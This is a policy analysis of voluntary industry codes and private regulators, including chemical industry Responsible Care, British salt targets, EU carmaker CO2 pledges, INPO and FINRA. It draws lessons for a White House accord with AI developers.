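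Ayres and Braithwaite recommend an *enforcement pyramid*, in which sanctions become harsher and rarer towards the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, which settles most cases. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator goes back to cooperating. Game theorists call this strategy *tit for tat*, in which a player cooperates first, punishes cheating promptly and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

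Persuasion comes first partly because it costs less than punishment. Constant punishment also antagonises managers who wanted to do the right thing, and leads trade associations to teach their members how to resist. But if regulators only persuade, firms that care mainly about profit will take advantage. Escalation also discourages stalling, because a firm that can delay compliance by negotiating saves money for as long as the talks last, unless penalties rise during them.

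In the worked example, a modest penalty can get more effort from the firm than a law that is unlikely to pass. Once the chance of the law has fallen to 0.04, the threat of it sustains an effort of only 2. Suppose officials can also impose a penalty that costs the firm 32, and the firm thinks there is an even chance that they would. The expected cost of that penalty alone is 16, which is enough to sustain an effort of 4.

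Ayres and Braithwaite propose a similar pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom and ordinary government regulation, with automatic punishments, is at the top. They argue that self-regulation is more likely to work when industries know the government can move up the pyramid.

Ayres and Braithwaite place what they call *enforced self-regulation* just above self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. Their example of the advantage is company accounts. A general duty to publish "true and fair" accounts is too vague to enforce, because a company can always find an expert to defend its methods. Detailed rules for everyone would suit some companies badly. Rules written for one company can be detailed and still fit its business.

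The company would also have an internal compliance group, whose director must tell the agency whenever managers reject the group's recommendations. The accord's internal checking teams have no such duty. The drawback of enforced self-regulation is that companies worried about cost will draft weak rules, and the agency must then negotiate with each of them. This would be a huge task in an industry with thousands of factories, but a much smaller one with the few companies that develop frontier models.

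The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that one group had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. The data were not enough to tell whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others. Tit for tat also needs repeated encounters, because a profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once will cheat if it gets the benefit of the doubt. Regulators also have less reason to be patient when the first serious breach could be a disaster.

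Officials may also choose not to escalate. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless third parties take part alongside government and business. These might be residents' groups in nursing homes or trade unions in mines. Only the president and company heads signed the White House accord.

### Free riding among several firms

When several firms face the threat of a law, each would like the others to pay for the measures that prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines what happens when a government sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it.

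In the simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of 100. Reducing emissions to *e* lowers a firm's profit by (10 − *e*)². The government wants total emissions of 16. If the firms miss that target, it will tax emissions at $4 a unit, leaving each firm with a profit of 64. The table shows the firms' profits.

| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
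| **Firm A joins** | A: 96, B: 96 | A: 84, B: 100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A: 100, B: 84 | A: 64, B: 64 |

If both join, each cuts its emissions to 8 and earns 96. But either firm could then leave and earn 100, because the other would rather cut to 6 and earn 84 than let the tax reduce its profit to 64. In the stable outcome, exactly one firm joins. The industry still meets its target, but one firm makes all the cuts, and the total cost is 16 instead of 8 because deeper cuts cost more per unit.

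In a larger industry, the firms that join are the smallest group that can meet the target and still do better than under the tax. Each member stays because the agreement would collapse if it left. A group may also fail to form. When Dawson and Segerson tightened the target to 12 units, a firm that joined alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax, so neither firm joining was also a stable outcome.

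This fairly hopeful result depends on the tax costing firms more than the voluntary cuts. If the government threatened only a rule requiring each firm to make the same cuts, firms could meet the target voluntarily only if all of them joined the agreement, and they would gain nothing from it.

It also depends on one firm's extra effort making up for another's shortfall. This is true of many kinds of pollution, where the total matters. It is much less true of AI safety, because careful testing by one company does not stop another company's model from causing an accident. A code that covers most of an industry could therefore meet a pollution target, but a similar code for AI could still leave the public exposed to the least careful developer. It therefore matters more that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

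### Unequal firms and hidden effort

The firms in these examples are identical, but a simple difference in costs changes little. If one firm's costs are all twice as high, a code costs it 2*a*² and the law costs it 200. The twos cancel, so the firm still accepts an effort of up to 10√*p*.

Differences in how firms judge the threat of a law matter more. A firm that puts the chance of a law at 0.25 will accept an effort of up to 5. A competitor with better political connections may put it at 0.04 and refuse anything above 2. If the code needs both signatures, it will require no more than 2. Similarly, Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Leaving that firm out would let the others agree on more, but it could then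 free ride on them.

The examples also assume that everyone can see how much effort a firm makes. Suppose instead that a firm can sign a code, do nothing, and be found out with probability *d*. If the chance of a law after exposure is 0.25, the expected cost of cheating is 25*d*. The firm complies only if the cost of its effort, *a*², is no greater than that. To sustain an effort of 2.5, the level at which the public breaks even, outsiders must catch at least one cheat in four. If they catch only 16% of cheats, the firm will sustain an effort of at most 2, even though the threat of a law is unchanged.

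Stronger threats and better audits can therefore partly substitute for each other. Doubling the chance of catching a cheating firm has the same effect on it as doubling the chance that exposure leads to a law. But neither works without the other, because an auditor's report has little effect if nobody will act on it, and even a determined legislature can't respond to breaches it never hears about.

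### When the law would be bad or late

The calculations so far assume that all the effort the law requires goes into protecting the public. Many defenders of codes dispute this, particularly for technologies that legislators do not understand well. If the law still costs the firm 100 but half of the required effort goes into paperwork that protects nobody, the law provides 5 units of protection instead of 10. At a 0.25 chance of passing, the public can expect only 1.25 units without a code. Even the weak code that remained after the threat collapsed, with an effort of 2, is now better for the public than no code.

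A late law has a similar effect. Suppose a good law would take four years to come into force, while a code starts today. Over the first ten years, the law would provide an average of 6 units of protection a year, or 1.5 after allowing for its 0.25 chance of passing. A code with an effort of 2 is better over that period. But if the code permanently prevents the law, the public is worse off overall after twenty years. People who expect the most dangerous decisions about AI to come within a few years have reason to give those early years more weight.

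Ayres and Braithwaite add that legislatures are even slower to remove outdated business regulations than to pass new ones. A company can drop its own outdated rules much sooner, but it can weaken useful ones just as quickly.

A voluntary code can also be stricter than the law firms would otherwise face, because it saves them the expense of lobbying. In Glachant's model, the firm pays to persuade legislators to weaken the law. Suppose it could spend 13 to lower the required effort from 10 to 6, and an effort of 6 costs 36. Its total cost would be 49, so it would accept a voluntary agreement requiring an effort of up to 7, which also costs 49. Glachant found that if firms always keep their agreements, some agreement is always better than the lobbied law, though never as good as the ideal one. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reached a similar result for a contest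 between polluters and an environmental lobby.

But lobbying can also make firms more likely to break their agreements. The punishment for breaking a code is a law, so a firm that can weaken the law has less to fear from cheating. When Glachant allowed for this, neither codes nor laws were better in every case. Which was better depended on how easily lobbying swayed the legislature and how much weight the firm gave to future costs. Critics therefore need to do more than compare a code with the law they would like, since lobbying could weaken that law too. If a code's supporters believe the legislature is too weak to pass a good law, they cannot also rely on it to enforce the code.

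Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In such cases a weak code does the public little harm, because no law would have passed anyway. The danger is that officials will call a law impossible without having seriously tried to pass one.

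Most of these models also assume that officials want what is best for the public. Hansen considered agreements made in less favourable political conditions and could not rule out that some would raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. Giving the legislature an effective veto over agreements reduced this risk but did not remove it. Congress did not have to approve the White House accord.

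## Have collective codes changed behaviour in other industries?

Economic models show how a code can help or harm the public, but not how often each happens. To find out, researchers have compared what firms did with and without codes. The best evidence comes from US chemical companies, which must by law report the toxic emissions from each factory. European food and car companies also made promises about the salt in people's diets and the carbon dioxide from new cars, both of which governments could measure.

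### Who joins a code

Firms that join a code may already differ from those that stay out, a problem researchers call *selection bias*. Comparing the two groups can therefore make a code look more or less effective than it is. A firm that already plans to replace a dirty factory can easily promise to cut pollution, so the code may get credit for a cut that would have happened anyway. A firm with old equipment and a bad reputation may join because it needs to look respectable, and if many such firms join, a useful code can appear ineffective.

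Comparing the same firms before and after they join does not solve the problem, as the German cement pledge showed. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran 33/50, a voluntary programme on toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) note that one study credited the programme with significant cuts, but according to a later one, the effect vanished when changes over time were taken into account.

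The design of a code also affects who joins. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes his study with Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile and paper industries. Heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox suggests that the risk of expulsion keeps out firms that want only the label, though with four programmes it is hard to rule out other differences between the industries as the explanation.

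Industries also self-select into adopting codes. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself. An industry with a code may therefore have a worse record than one without because it had more problems to begin with.

### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against chemical companies, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. In the US, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

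Responsible Care contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. It required companies to reduce their waste continuously but did not specify by how much. A company could meet that requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so by the time of the first large study.

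*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox used the emissions that facilities reported to the EPA and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, so that large members wouldn't look dirty merely because of their size. They classified a facility as dirty if it emitted more than this estimate and clean if it emitted less.

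They found that members polluted more than comparable firms when the code began and then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than two.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A trade association that published only that figure could have presented its code as a success. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

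There are two reasons for caution about the finding that members improved more slowly. First, the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, which removes any fixed difference between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, though, so it could easily miss a real effect. Second, members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

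Third, the code may also have improved environmental practices among non-members. Under the code, members were asked to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers, and campaigners may have looked harder at the companies that stayed out. A comparison between members and non-members cannot detect a benefit shared by both groups, and any extra progress by non-members would make the code look less effective.

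### Correcting for selection

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove selection bias with an *instrumental variable*, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the measured outcome.

They give the example of Dow Chemical, which might join the code because local regulators are pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about the Louisiana plant caused the decision. If the code works, plants that became members this way should pollute less than similar plants outside it. The method assumes that whatever Dow learns from cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. The researchers tested for signs that their instruments were invalid and found none, but such tests cannot prove the assumption.

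An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the gap was 3% to 5% and not statistically significant. Most of the apparent harm was due to the kind of firm that joined. The code's plausible effect ranged from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% increase.

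The version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, had a worse result. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more weighted pollution than comparable plants, at a time when average emissions across all plants were falling by 4% a year. The estimate changed so much between versions that the exact figure is unreliable, and it is uncertain whether the code made pollution worse at all. The finding that membership did not cut pollution substantially is much more reliable, because it appears in both versions and in earlier work by King and Lenox, which used different methods.

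### Fewer accidents under the same code

The same researchers found that Responsible Care did far better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They used regulatory pressure on a firm over its pollution as an instrument for membership, because it could push the firm to join but should not affect accidents at a particular plant.

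They also matched members with non-members that looked similar in the data, and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That is about 15% of the 4.3 or so accidents per 100 plants that the first estimate implies members would otherwise have had. Matching cannot allow for differences that do not appear in the data, such as how seriously managers take safety. The instrument has a weakness too, since a firm under pressure over pollution may replace old equipment and make its plants safer in the process. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

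Responsible Care succeeded here even though it had no fines and the association had expelled nobody. Government safety inspectors could still fine companies, but they covered non-members too, so their presence alone does not explain why members did better.

The difference between safety and pollution is most likely due to who is harmed. An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its workers, so managers have good reason to use any advice that helps prevent one. Much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. A code that spreads good practice can work without penalties when firms already want the result, but advice alone gives them little reason to pay to protect others. For AI companies, this suggests that a code will do more to stop a model from damaging its developer's own systems than to stop it from harming people outside the company.

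The safety benefit may also have been temporary. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant effect on safety in data from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the code mainly helped early members in its first years, or that the rest of the industry later caught up.

### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care's critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked whether members complied. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996. When the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

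In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The unflattering research contributed to this decision. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report in which his work with Lenox is credited with a direct role in improving the programme. Certification was compulsory from 2005. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

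If weak checking had been the code's main fault, members' performance should have improved after 2005 compared with that of other chemical companies. Researchers tested this with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years. Permanent differences between the groups and recessions that hit both equally do not affect the result.

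*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported preliminary results that depended heavily on the measure used. In the simplest comparison, members' emissions fell by about 58,000 pounds more per facility than other companies' did. But members had started with much higher emissions, and in percentage terms their emissions fell no faster. There were signs of a stronger effect in 2009 and 2010. The final study, which covered 821 plants, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019).

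Certification did not noticeably improve safety either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents.

The auditors may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Their task was also limited. They checked that each company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, but the company decided how ambitious those goals were, so a company with modest goals could pass. External auditors under the White House accord will face the same problem if they assess only whether controls work as the company intended.

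Another possible reason is that certification had little left to add. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Non-members had to follow those rules too, which would have narrowed the gap between them and members.

In a study cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Michael Givel used once-confidential industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, it largely failed, because most of the code became law within 14 years. The rules might still have come sooner or been stricter without the code. The code might also have made them easier to write by showing which practices were workable. The studies of pollution and accidents cannot settle this, because they compare companies subject to the same laws.

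### Salt before and after the Responsibility Deal

Britain's attempt to cut salt in food allows a comparison of two voluntary schemes in the same country. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body independent of the food companies, set out to lower average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency consulted the industry and in 2006 published salt targets for 85 types of food. It could not fine companies that missed them.

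The agency had two good measures of progress, a database of the salt in processed foods and a survey of how much salt people excreted in their urine over 24 hours. A company could exaggerate its efforts in a report, but the urine results would improve only if people ate less salt.

Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits. The agency also ran a public campaign, after which 43% of adults said they were trying to eat less salt, up from 34%. Some of the fall in intake may have come from people's own choices. Intake stayed well above the 6-gram goal. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites a fall in intake of only 1 gram a day between 2000 and 2018.

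In 2011 a new government moved salt reduction in England into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges and reported on their own progress. Ministers presented it as a faster and cheaper alternative to regulation. The salt targets remained, but the independent agency no longer led the work.

Anthony Laverty and colleagues examined the change in a 2019 study using an *interrupted time series*, which measures a trend before a policy changes and tests whether it shifts afterwards. Between 2003 and 2010, men's average salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year and women's by 0.12 grams. From 2011 the yearly falls slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women. Using a simulation of the English population, the researchers estimated that the slower trend had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease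 and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer by 2018.

The study covers the whole population, not only the customers of companies that signed, so selection bias is not a problem. But nobody could observe what would have happened if the agency had stayed in charge, and Laverty and colleagues assumed that the earlier trend would have continued. Progress might have slowed anyway, since companies make the easiest changes first and customers may notice when a product loses more of its salt. If so, the Deal caused fewer extra cases than the simulation suggests.

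Studies of the earlier programme depend on a similar assumption. Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues (2017), in *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies*, estimated the programme's benefits by assuming that people would otherwise have kept eating as much salt as in 2003. If companies would have cut some salt anyway, this method overstates those benefits.

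In 2015 Cécile Knai and colleagues assessed the Deal using the plans and progress reports of organisations that had signed its food pledges, rather than by extending a trend. They judged that 37% of the actions were clearly under way before the organisation signed and that another 37% possibly were, so companies could keep many of their promises without doing anything new. Many progress reports were too vague to show what the organisation had done. The pledges also left out some of the measures with the best evidence, such as changing prices and restricting advertising.

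The salt programme before 2011 is the better candidate for a voluntary scheme that succeeded without formal penalties. A public body set the targets, published them and measured the results, so it was not a pure industry code. Neither scheme had fines, so penalties cannot explain the difference between them. The change in who set the targets and checked progress is a more plausible explanation, although one country's experience cannot prove it.

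### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the association of European carmakers promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average in 1995 was about 186 grams, so the promise meant cutting emissions per kilometre by a quarter. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The EU wanted 120 grams by 2010 at the latest and hoped that taxes and fuel-economy labels would make up the difference. The Commission warned that it would propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

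Emissions fell steadily but too slowly. By 2008 the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams, so the industry had achieved roughly 70% of the promised reduction. It was clear well before then that the carmakers would miss the target, and in 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. A 2009 regulation set a limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for every gram above it.

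Part of the problem was that the 1998 promise applied to the association's average. No single company broke the promise if the average was too high, and a maker of heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones would do more. Dawson and Segerson described this free riding in their model of industry-wide targets. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars.

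Emissions then fell faster. The average dropped by 27 grams in five years, to about 127 grams by 2013, compared with a drop of 32 grams over the previous 13 years. The law was not the only cause, since high fuel prices, the recession and new taxes on high-emission cars also led people to buy smaller models. Manufacturers also got better at producing low results in laboratory tests, so emissions on the road fell by less than the official figures.

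Whether the agreement delayed the law depends on what governments could have passed in 1998. The regulation came eleven years after the promise, and its first binding limits applied three years after that. If a similar law was possible in 1998, Europe lost more than a decade of stricter limits. But countries with large car industries had strong reasons to resist one, and the EU had no common system for tracking emissions from new cars. If a law had little chance of passing until the mid-2000s, the agreement may have brought some reductions that would not otherwise have happened.

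The annual monitoring that exposed the shortfall and gave officials the data to set individual targets in the later law came from a separate EU decision in 2000, which required member states to record and report the emissions of new cars. The agreement is also sometimes credited with making that law possible because of this monitoring, but governments could have collected the same data without accepting a voluntary target. The agreement itself contributed a target figure and a deadline, which made it hard for carmakers to argue in 2007 that they had done what they promised.

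### Inspections behind the promise

Responsible Care, the salt programme and the car agreement all depended partly on what public authorities did. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the role of public authorities more directly in 2010, using records of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to policing themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these self-policing facilities went on to improve.

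Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. This fits the contrast King and Lenox draw between Responsible Care and the US nuclear industry, whose private overseer was backed by a federal regulator. A government that cuts inspections because an industry has promised to police itself may therefore make the industry less likely to keep that promise.

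A less expected finding was that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that such threats can undermine managers' own sense of obligation. A simpler possible explanation is that a company signing to escape a particular penalty gets what it wants as soon as it signs, while one that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep complying.

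This complicates the argument from bargaining models that firms promise more when a law is more likely. The threat of a law may get firms to sign demanding terms but not to carry them out, and officials who count signatures could mistake signing for compliance. Selection is a concern in this study too, because facilities that volunteer without a threat may already have meant to improve.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. These are the firms whose conduct the public would most like a code to change, and a regulator that relaxes its checks on every signatory would relax them for these firms too.

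## Why did self-regulation take hold in nuclear power and securities?

The US nuclear power and securities industries have private regulators much stricter than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Nuclear power companies founded theirs after an accident, and no law requires them to belong. The securities regulator exists because of an act of Congress, and stockbroking firms must join it to deal with the public. Each regulator works alongside a government agency that can punish the same firms directly.

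### How one accident threatened every utility

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own too. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed. Each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but afterwards executives saw that a badly run plant in another state could ruin their own business. Rees called the unsafe utilities a "mutual internal threat".

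This threat reduced the incentive to free-ride. No utility could make up for another's meltdown by running its own reactors better, so each had a reason to check on the others and help pay for the checks.

The Price-Anderson Act also made utilities share the cost of accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response.

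### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO's methods as a possible model for oil companies and described them in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). About 20 people took part in each inspection. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other plants for that visit only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then wrote up its findings. It also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

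Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO named only the plants that got a 1.

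The other executives understood the business well enough to recognise a poor excuse, and they stood to lose from an accident. They could also lend the weaker plant some of their own experts. The White House accord has no similar meeting, so the heads of competing AI companies do not have to hear what an auditor found.

Insurance gave INPO's grades financial consequences. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure their plants against accident damage, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company, provides essentially all of this cover, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). NEIL charges less for sites with top grades. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that left would have to tell NEIL how it planned to replace INPO's oversight, and might lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011.

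INPO can also afford good inspectors. It matches industry salaries, which government agencies usually cannot do. It has an annual budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, according to INPO's section of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had $15 million when Third Way criticised its funding.

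### Secrecy, with a public regulator behind it

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. It shares lessons with other utilities but removes the site's name. It argues that employees would stop speaking frankly if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Because the reports are confidential, people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade, and independent researchers cannot easily check whether low grades predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

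The secrecy has limits. NEIL receives copies of the reports. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also does its own inspections, so it does not depend on INPO for all its information.

The two regulators needed each other at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. Only the NRC could order a shutdown, and it did so in 1987, prompted in part by INPO's warnings. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

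US plants have become much more reliable since 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation doses for workers. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and every utility joined INPO. Researchers therefore cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice.

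INPO and the NRC both miss some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from both organizations had visited the plant for years without finding the damage.

INPO now has to win over companies that have never been through a nuclear accident together. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Some newcomers may join later, when they need insurance.

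The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, says the industry's strong safety culture justifies this, and describes INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. But that culture developed among utilities that both bodies had inspected for decades, so it is much weaker evidence about start-ups that INPO has never inspected.

### How brokers got a private regulator

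Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. Thousands of dealers traded outside the stock exchanges, too many for the new agency to supervise closely. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, later said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

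Dealers could stay out of NASD at first, but the act let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Staying out was therefore expensive long before 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people and gets most of its income from members' fees. It has to file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC also examines FINRA and hears appeals from the firms and people FINRA punishes.

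According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, choosing firms according to risk, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations in response to a complaint or another warning sign. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC and other authorities. The table combines the report's 2025 figures with earlier ones from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
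|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred from the industry | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Repayments ordered to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

FINRA clearly uses its powers, unlike the association behind Responsible Care. But it bars and suspends fewer people than it did in 2020. That could be because brokers behave better or because FINRA has become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the number of punishments alone.

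### Capture and missed frauds

*Capture* means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. NASD's clearest case involved the Nasdaq stock market, which it also ran. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its dealers. As a safeguard, public representatives then gained a majority on NASD's board.

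Outsiders could discover the problem from records of the dealers' quotes, and the SEC could then punish the private regulator itself. This safeguard may now weaken. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

Critics also say that FINRA is too lenient with large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

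In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and returned about twice that amount to its members in rebates. The rebates show a conflict of interest in this kind of funding, because FINRA's board must choose between spending a surplus on supervision and returning it to the firms it supervises. They are not evidence of leniency, since they followed a year of heavy trading and strong investment returns. FINRA has tried to remove a different conflict, dependence on fines for income, by assuming in its budget that it will collect none.

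FINRA and NASD also failed to stop Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member while he ran an enormous fraud from the same company. FINRA argued that it had no authority over investment advice, the part of the business where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and missed the fraud despite repeated complaints, so giving the private regulator's work to a government agency would not by itself have been enough to catch him.

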